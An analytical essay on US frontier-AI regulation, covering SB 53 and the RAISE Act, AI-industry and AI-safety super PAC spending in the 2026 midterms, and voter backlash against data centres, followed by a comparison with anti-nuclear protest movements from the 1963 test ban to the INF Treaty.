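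President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can deter legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill resembling SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

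The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE. An earlier House draft would have frozen state laws for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it.

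The industry argues that companies need a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group of technology companies, says conflicting requirements are hardest on small businesses, which may withdraw from some states. This worry is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for these two statutes, because their main duties are now nearly the same and apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia replies that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states must be able to respond to new dangers.

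At the start of December 2026, no federal statute overrode either law. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan had proposed turning the FRONTIER Act into a "floor", under which stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not released the full text. Illinois had also passed a law, which takes effect on the same day as RAISE and includes the independent audits California had dropped.

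### What outside pressure changed

Advocacy groups probably made the largest difference at the start, by sponsoring SB 1047 when few legislators anywhere were working on AI catastrophes. The fight over that bill led Newsom to appoint his experts, their report shaped SB 53, and Hochul used SB 53 as her template. Some state would very likely have regulated frontier AI eventually, since companies had already made voluntary safety commitments and the European Union had passed its own law. But without the campaign, California seems unlikely to have done so by 2025.

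Hochul's December rewrite is unusually good evidence of what the final negotiations changed, because it shows what she wanted before they began. If the reports about it are right, the 72-hour deadline, the new office and the higher fine for repeat violations are roughly what the sponsors and their allies won in about a week. The gain may be smaller than it looks, since negotiators often start by offering less than they expect to concede.

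There is much less evidence that ordinary constituents influenced either governor. Parents wrote to Hochul asking her not to change the bill, but she changed it substantially. Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another, though majorities apparently favoured strong rules both times. Industry's influence on the details is easier to show, at least in California, where the legislature's own analysis attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns. Its influence in New York is less clear. Hochul's rewrite went further than the state's own technology lobby had asked, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, and she described the signed law as a common benchmark with California.

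### Company conduct

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is hardly any public evidence that it has changed what companies do. Anthropic told California's legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones. The New York legislature wrote much the same into RAISE, but added that not all developers disclosed enough. A safety plan on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the company published it because of the law.

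The law could still stop companies from abandoning their safety commitments. Anthropic argued that competition might otherwise push developers to cut their safety and disclosure programmes. Bores said that some developers had already released models without the safety documents they had promised the White House in 2023. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety plan, whereas it could not be fined for breaking a voluntary promise. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and a company can avoid it by promising less in its plan.

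New York may produce better evidence. Its attorney general announced a unit for enforcing AI law on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new state research centre, with funding of $55 million according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), will help review the companies' plans. California's first summary of incident reports is due by 1 January 2027, but it will leave out the companies' names and cannot show which incidents they would have disclosed without the law.

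## AI money and AI voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

Bores's work on the RAISE Act made him the first major target of AI investors trying to influence a congressional election. They then spent money on dozens of other races in the 2026 midterms, which decided every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most governorships. A rival group that wanted stricter rules spent a similar amount. Many voters turned against AI without much prompting from either side, mostly for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

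### The two networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports light AI regulation under a single national framework that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on federal filings. The network can support friendly candidates in both parties through its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission.

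Public First started a few months later as a counterweight. It supports stricter AI rules and opposes blocking state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run its party arms, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Its parent non-profit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Scripps News reported that the non-profit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

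Anthropic did not pay for the election advertisements directly. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that the company barred the non-profit from spending its donations on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PACs. Restricted money can still help a campaign, because it pays for other work and so frees unrestricted donations for elections. Critics say Anthropic wants rules that would suit its own business. Leading the Future's donors also have money at stake, since several own large parts of AI companies.

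Both networks say they want some national standards and protection for children online, so they disagree less than their quarrel suggests. They differ over how strict the standards should be and, above all, whether states may go further.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had criticised the industry, and he lost. Many people credited Fairshake with producing the most crypto-friendly Congress yet.

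The method is to collect far more money than any one race needs, spend heavily against one prominent opponent, and support likely allies in both parties. Other politicians then see what might happen to them if they oppose the industry. The advertisements need not mention the industry. One from American Mission promoted a Republican candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026).

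How much a legislator has to fear depends on how likely she is to be targeted and how likely the attack is to make her lose her seat. Leading the Future had raised about $75 million, enough for nine campaigns of $8 million. If those campaigns were aimed at random among the 435 House members, each member would have a 2 per cent chance of being a target. The chance is much higher for the very few politicians who sponsor strict AI laws. Bores warned during his campaign that the spending would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate the industry (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

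The model also depends on a convincing victory, and Brown's defeat is weaker evidence of Fairshake's influence than commonly thought. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's spending.

### New York's 12th district

Jerry Nadler, a Democrat, was retiring from a safe seat in Manhattan, so the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose his successor. Micah Lasher, a state legislator, was the early favourite. He had worked for Nadler, Governor Hochul and Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, and all three supported him. The other candidates included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer who had become one of Trump's sharpest critics (Nichols 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*).

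Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and spent about $8 million against Bores, the only candidate it opposed. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data-analysis company Palantir and taking donations from its employees. AI-safety groups then spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Over $13 million of that came from Public First's Democratic arm, $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group of AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting Lasher, who won by about 39 per cent to 35.

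On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, traders gave Bores a 10 per cent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent on the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent, as the other candidates' chances fell. An independent poll in April showed Bores nine points behind. Polls in May showed a gap of four points or less, and some showed him ahead.

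Bores's position improved while Leading the Future was attacking him. The attack may have caused some of that improvement, because it turned a local primary into a national story, brought him friendly coverage and provoked much of the spending on his behalf. It could also have lost him votes that his allies' spending won back, and the polls can't separate the two effects. There is also little sign that the safety groups' money helped. Much of it arrived near the end, and the final margin was no better for Bores than the May polls. Outside spending was nearly even if Bloomberg's money is included, with at least $18 million spent against Bores or for Lasher and about $19 million for Bores.

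Even if Leading the Future cost Bores the seat, its spending changed little in Congress. Lasher, who won the seat, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future responded with a general statement of its priorities and did not celebrate. Bores's donors had a similar problem, because they spent over $19 million supporting a legislator who would have made AI his main work against one who would probably vote the same way. Flynn's backers faced the same problem in Oregon, though Bores, who already held elected office, came much closer to winning than Flynn did.

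Both networks were also trying to influence politicians elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help. What happened in New York gave politicians reason to expect both. The attack also cost Leading the Future further donations. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

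### Who won in November

According to a Bloomberg count that NDTV Profit republished a few days after the election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won seats, as did 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including a very close one for the Senate in Mississippi, so its final success rate would be between 85 and 90 per cent.

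These rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Suppose 40 of Leading the Future's candidates each had a 97 per cent chance of winning without help, and the other eight had an even chance. About 43 of the 48 would then win even if the money had no effect. The real proportions seem to have been roughly similar. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

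White, in *Election results*, tracked crypto and AI money together and found that the donors got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 per cent. Only 72 per cent of the money was on the winning side, because donors spend most where the result is in doubt.

Leading the Future lost most of its close races. The amounts below come from federal filings and press accounts such as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

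| Race | Candidate | Leading the Future's support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | $5.2 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Over $500,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Over $300,000, in the primary | Won |

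The three candidates who lost were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so this record is not a fairer test than the 41 of 48. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. A better test would compare each candidate who got AI money with candidates from the same party, in similar seats, who got none.

Public First could point to two winning candidates who had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel won a swing seat in Colorado after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. San Francisco would have elected a Democrat anyway, and Rutinel benefited from the national swing, so neither result is good evidence that the money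 mattered. But both men know how to draft an AI law, roughly the kind of expertise that Flynn's supporters had wanted Congress to have on pandemics.

Published spending totals vary widely because they count different things. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million for or against candidates for Congress, according to federal filings, which is consistent with TechCrunch's figure of $27.4 million for the primaries plus the $10 million for the general election. Bloomberg put the network's total at $54 million or more, and Public First put its own at more than $63 million. These larger totals probably include state races and work by affiliated non-profits. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to White's tracker. Leading the Future announced sums of $100 million to $140 million, but these included pledges, some of which were never paid. By any of these counts,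 the AI networks spent less than Fairshake, which spent $166 million, and much less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

### South Carolina and the national swing

In competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you".

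One race is too little evidence for that conclusion. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that the AI groups spent most of their money on the race in the final weeks, when a seat that had looked safe was already in danger. The groups chose the race because Graham was in trouble, so her defeat doesn't show that their support hurt her. Andrews also campaigned on other technology issues, including stronger online protection for children and phone-free schools.

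Democrats gained almost everywhere. In *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, the technology writer Lex Friedman (2026) counted at least seven Senate seats that changed hands, including one in Kansas, and cited a projection that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. By 5 November, Democrats had also gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. A swing that broad must have had causes well beyond AI advertising in 68 congressional races.

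In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most said that the economy or the state of democracy was the country's top issue, and about 4 in 10 said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In the same election, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate from Ohio, beating another crypto-backed candidate. Politicians who had taken his first defeat as a warning about such money now have some reason to think that the danger passes when the public mood changes.

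### What voters were worried about

In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*; Bloomberg).

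The 56 per cent figure is easy to misread because voters could call any number of issues major. AI and data centres came last of the five issues in the election-day poll cited in HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, behind subjects such as corruption, the war in Iran and the cost of living. In June, Rogelberg reported a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen the most. Voters with opinions about data centres also did not necessarily base their votes on those opinions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

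Local ballot measures give better evidence because people were voting only on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 contests on 3 November. They approved 27 measures to limit or oppose data centres, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Other counts range from 33 to 43, partly because some journalists wrote before all the results were in and trackers included different measures.

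Those votes were about electricity, water, noise and land. Many of the measures capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. None of the measures requires a company to test a model for dangerous abilities or keep it under human control. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centres have come to represent fears of losing jobs, higher energy prices and corrupt technology companies. He may be right, but a general dislike of the industry is different from believing that AI could kill everyone.

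A few politicians did talk about extinction. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology executives were building bunkers while creating something that "risks human extinction" (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*). Bores had gone further by proposing independent safety tests of frontier models and a possible kill switch. Because he lost to a candidate with similar views, we can infer little from his defeat about whether voters want those measures. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so we can't tell how many of the 56 per cent were thinking about loss of control.

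Politicians can address one concern about AI without addressing another. A governor can pause data center construction, and Congress can restrict chatbots for children, while frontier developers remain free to test their models as they please. Supporters of stricter rules hope that public anger will spread to how developers test their models, but it might equally fade once electricity bills stop rising.

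Limits on data centres could affect catastrophic risk directly, since frontier AI needs enormous computing power. Most local measures probably won't, because state law often protects approved projects and developers can build in another town. Texas matters more because it accounts for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Its governor-elect, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium, but this would reduce the danger only if developers used the delay to make their systems safer and did not build abroad instead.

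Texas also has the clearest case of voters changing a policy. In 2025 the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development. As opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott still lost the election, but he had changed course before anyone voted. Nothing in his earlier record suggests he would have done so without the public anger.

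### Whether the winners will do what their backers wanted

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship. Donalds then publicly backed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Public First had also run advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Both networks could therefore count his win as a success, although he seems to agree with Public First on pre-emption, the issue that divides them most.

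Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who got $1.1 million from Leading the Future, said after his election that he wanted federal guardrails and that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, stayed closer to the network's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First had helped win a narrow primary, promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal technical standards.

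Statements made in the week after an election commit the speaker to little, and candidates in safe seats could have won without the money. Advertisements that never mention AI also don't publicly commit the winner to any position on it. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. That seems plausible for visible subjects such as data centres. On technical details, as with the state laws, organised donors may still get much of what they want.

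### The 60-vote threshold

Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and expects AI safety to be a test for candidates in 2028. Leading the Future also claimed successes. It said it had concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and shape their views, and it plans to spend again in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

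Hunt is right about ordinary bills. Senate rules require 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most legislation, so 41 can stop a bill that a majority supports. Democrats held 47 seats before the election and gained at least seven. If every Democrat voted for a bill, they would still need six Republican votes, or four if they also won the Alaska and Mississippi races, which were undecided on the morning after the election. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

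This makes a strict federal law easier to block or dilute than to pass, which helps Leading the Future. But the group's main goal, a national framework that overrides state laws, would have to meet the same threshold. In 2025, Republicans tried to avoid it by putting a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but the attempt failed. With Democrats in control of both houses, Republicans can't try this again for at least two years.

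Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without 60 votes, and Senator Ed Markey has already promised technology executives many of them. State legislatures can also keep passing laws, and Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state chambers. If Congress does nothing, SB 53 and the RAISE Act will remain law unless a court strikes them down. Keeping these laws suits Public First better than Leading the Future.

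## Protest against nuclear arms: the 1963 test ban and the 1980s freeze

Opposition to nuclear testing in the 1950s, like opposition to data centres in 2026, grew out of local concerns. It spread once parents learned that radioactive dust from distant explosions was getting into milk. In the 1980s, a larger movement called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. Major treaties followed both movements, the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. Neither treaty was quite what American protesters had asked for, and the leaders who signed them had reasons other than the protests.

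### Fallout in milk and teeth

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The fallout drifted around the world and fell with the rain. It contained strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium and so passed from grass to cows to milk, and then into children's bones and teeth. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. In 2001 two US health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

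In 1958 a group of scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published its first results in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), which showed that strontium-90 in teeth had risen as testing increased. The survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth and gave families evidence about their own children that did not come from the agency responsible for the bombs.

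The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, began in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement that called on all countries to stop testing. The magazine editor Norman Cousins wrote the text, and 48 prominent Americans signed it, as Wittner recounts in *Looking Back*. Women Strike for Peace followed on 1 November 1961 with a one-day protest in about 60 cities, where its organisers counted 50,000 women.

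President Eisenhower was already worried about opinion abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, and that autumn all three nuclear powers suspended their tests. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Americans who disliked testing did not want their country to stop alone. In a 1963 survey, 82 per cent approved of President Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviet Union did.

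### How the powers reached a partial ban

Negotiators spent years trying to ban all tests but could not agree on verification. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It asked for eight to ten inspections a year, and Kennedy would have accepted five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

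Cousins became an unofficial go-between. With Kennedy's encouragement, he met Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963, and persuaded him that the quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War and wrote a draft for Kennedy's speechwriter. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in June, and Khrushchev praised it warmly. In July the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, and reached agreement in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

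Cousins's part in this is well documented, but few protesters have his access to a president. Kennedy also had strong reasons of his own. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, he especially wanted to isolate China before it tested a bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis had just shown both leaders how close a war could come. The mass movement better explains why governments were discussing a test ban at all, and why a treaty that ended only the fallout was still worth signing. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave the movement more credit. According to Amy Swerdlow's history *Women Strike for Peace* (1993), he mainly credited that group, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling with moving Kennedy towards the treaty. This is better evidence than a campaigner's own claim, because officials usually have little to gain from crediting protesters.

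### The campaign before the Senate vote

The treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. According to Cousins's memoir, *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), early mail to Congress ran about 15 to 1 against a test ban. To win over the public and the Senate, Kennedy set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely directed. By September, polls showed about 80 per cent of Americans in favour. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

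The public had favoured a test ban from the start, despite the apparent reversal. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963), published on 8 July before the final negotiations began, reported that 47 per cent supported an agreement without conditions, 26 per cent supported one with conditions such as inspections, and 17 per cent were opposed. Letters come from people who care enough to write, so most letters can oppose a measure that most people support. The campaign probably did more to get supporters writing than to change minds.

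The campaign also seems to have won over few senators. On 29 July, officials were already predicting 80 to 83 votes in favour, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*, and the treaty got 80. The campaign may still have kept the treaty from losing votes. The two leading senators on defence, Richard Russell and John Stennis, came out against it, and Time reported that several senators who voted for it in committee had reserved the right to change their minds.

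Kennedy also had to reassure the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring of other countries. Kennedy assured senators that the treaty did not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons to defend the country.

### What the treaty stopped and what it left

The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It was a great success as a public health measure, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain complied, which ended most of the fallout. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

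The 1963 test ban did little to slow the arms race. Meyer's *How to Save the World* notes that the number of nuclear tests rose after 1963 because the superpowers moved them underground. SANE had wanted a complete halt to testing as the start of disarmament, but most people lost interest in the rest of that programme once the fallout stopped. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how public concern about nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, although the arsenals kept growing. The Center for Defense Information's *Simultaneous Test Ban* (1985) still called for an end to all nuclear explosions.

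### The freeze campaign

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, suggested that America's scattered peace groups unite behind one demand. Several of them already wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

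That November, activists in western Massachusetts put the proposal on the ballot, and 59 of 62 towns approved it. It won in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Reagan then drew more people to the movement by beginning a huge military build-up and, in 1981, speaking publicly of a nuclear exchange that might stay limited to the battlefield. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to New York's Central Park in what was then the largest political demonstration in US history.

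In 1982, the freeze won referendums in nine of the ten states that voted on it, as well as in the District of Columbia and in 34 of 37 cities and counties. Only Arizona rejected it at the state level. Accounts give different totals because Wisconsin voted in September and the other nine states in November. About a third of the US electorate could take part, and more than 11 million people voted in favour, according to Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*. None of the votes bound the federal government.

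In national polls, about 72 per cent of people supported the freeze and 20 per cent opposed it. In California, where both sides campaigned hard and supporters spent about $2 million on advertising, the freeze won by only 52 per cent to 48. Support seems to have shrunk once people heard the other side.

The House came close to endorsing the freeze in August 1982, but voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a resolution that backed Reagan's approach to arms talks. After Democrats gained seats that November, the House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. By then the text had grown from 16 lines to 152 and left the president to decide "when and how" a freeze should happen. Leon Panetta, a Democratic congressman, said hawks and doves could both read anything they wanted into it. Within weeks the House also voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. The Senate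 rejected the freeze that autumn.

### Four ways protest can affect arms control

Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy* compares the protests against nuclear testing under Eisenhower and Kennedy with two campaigns under Reagan, the first for a freeze and the second for a complete test ban. Knopf finds that activists had some effect in all three cases, through a different combination of four mechanisms each time. The events of the 1980s suggest the conditions each mechanism needs to work.

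Activists can put electoral pressure on a president only when the public agrees with them and the president faces an election in which an opponent might benefit. In April 1982 Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the movement completely, and a third suggested borrowing the word "freeze" to win over its supporters. Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy and later his successor, ran a group that sent officials across the country to argue against the freeze.

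Maar and Peterson both used these White House papers but reached different conclusions. Maar thinks the movement forced a reluctant administration to rethink arms control. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, finds that officials never seriously considered a freeze as policy and treated it purely as a threat to Reagan's re-election. They looked for ways to split Catholics and evangelicals from the movement by stressing abortion. The memos support Peterson on this point. They prove that the White House was worried, but a worried government may improve its publicity instead of changing its policy.

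Protest can also divide the politicians and experts who decide policy, or change which side has a majority in Congress. This matters only if Congress controls something the president wants. Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles, but Congress funded only 50. The plan to move the missiles between sites across 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada had already collapsed, partly because ranchers, Native American communities and the Mormon church opposed it. After the administration lost a vote on the missile in late 1982, a group of legislators including Al Gore offered to support the missile in exchange for more serious arms talks. By late 1983 the administration had accepted their demand for a more flexible negotiating position. Disarmament groups disliked this bargain, but it is the clearest case of their pressure changing US policy.

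A third possibility is that some officials find the activists' ideas useful. This requires officials to disagree with one another. In 1981 Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who opposed most arms control, proposed that the United States cancel its planned medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. This "zero option" closely resembled the demand of European protesters, whose banners rejected the missiles of both sides. Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to one of their leaders that "we got the idea from your banners". Perle expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would let the United States deploy its missiles and blame Moscow.

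Finally, a foreign government can use a protest movement in its own diplomacy if it gains by appearing reasonable. In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced a halt to new medium-range missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union. The announcement made Reagan look stubborn. It also helped him portray the freeze as a Soviet idea, although an FBI report found that Moscow did not control the American movement.

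All of Knopf's cases involved a large movement, so comparing them cannot show how often presidents pursue arms control without one. They sometimes do, as in 2010, when the United States and Russia agreed on the New START treaty although there was no mass protest for arms control. Meyer adds that these movements tend to grow when experts and politicians are already divided, so the same division might produce both the protest and the change in policy.

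### Pressure from allies

European governments were the most vulnerable to protest. In 1979 NATO decided to station US cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering to negotiate over the Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at the region. Millions of people demonstrated against the plan, and the host governments needed to show their voters that the United States was really trying to negotiate. The Dutch government put off its decision on hosting missiles until 1985.

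Wittner's Boston Review interviews with former officials contain the best evidence that the protests mattered. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, a sceptic of arms control, recalled that allied ministers pressed harder for an agreement as the demonstrations grew. In December 1982 the secretary of state, George Shultz, warned Reagan that the allies could not withstand the pressure unless the United States made reasonable proposals. By March 1983 Shultz had persuaded Reagan to set the zero option aside temporarily and offer equal numbers of missiles on each side.

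Meyer distrusts interviews and memoirs as evidence of influence, since officials like to take the credit. He would look instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. The offer of March 1983 passes this test fairly well. Reagan preferred zero and the Pentagon did not want a compromise, so it is hard to see why he would have moved without pressure from Europe.

### Who should get credit for the INF Treaty?

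In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed about 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Wittner credits popular resistance, while others credit US military strength, Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, or Gorbachev. The order of events helps in judging between these explanations.

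| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1981 | Mass protests in Western Europe; Reagan proposes the zero option |
| Spring 1982 | The freeze reaches Congress; Reagan says a nuclear war "cannot be won" and proposes talks on long-range weapons |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces a missile defence programme and offers a compromise on missiles in Europe |
| November 1983 | US missiles arrive in Europe; Soviet negotiators walk out |
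| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on US-Soviet relations |
| November 1984 | Reagan wins re-election |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik but reach no agreement |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev stops insisting on limits to US missile defence as part of an INF deal |
| December 1987 | They sign the INF Treaty |

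The change in Reagan's language fits the movement's account best. He first said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" on 17 April 1982, and told protesters "I'm with you". A week of events about nuclear war in 650 communities began the next day. Gorbachev did not take power for another three years, and the US build-up had barely begun. The zero option came too early for the American freeze campaign to have caused it, but it came just after huge protests in Europe, and Reagan gave those protests as the reason.

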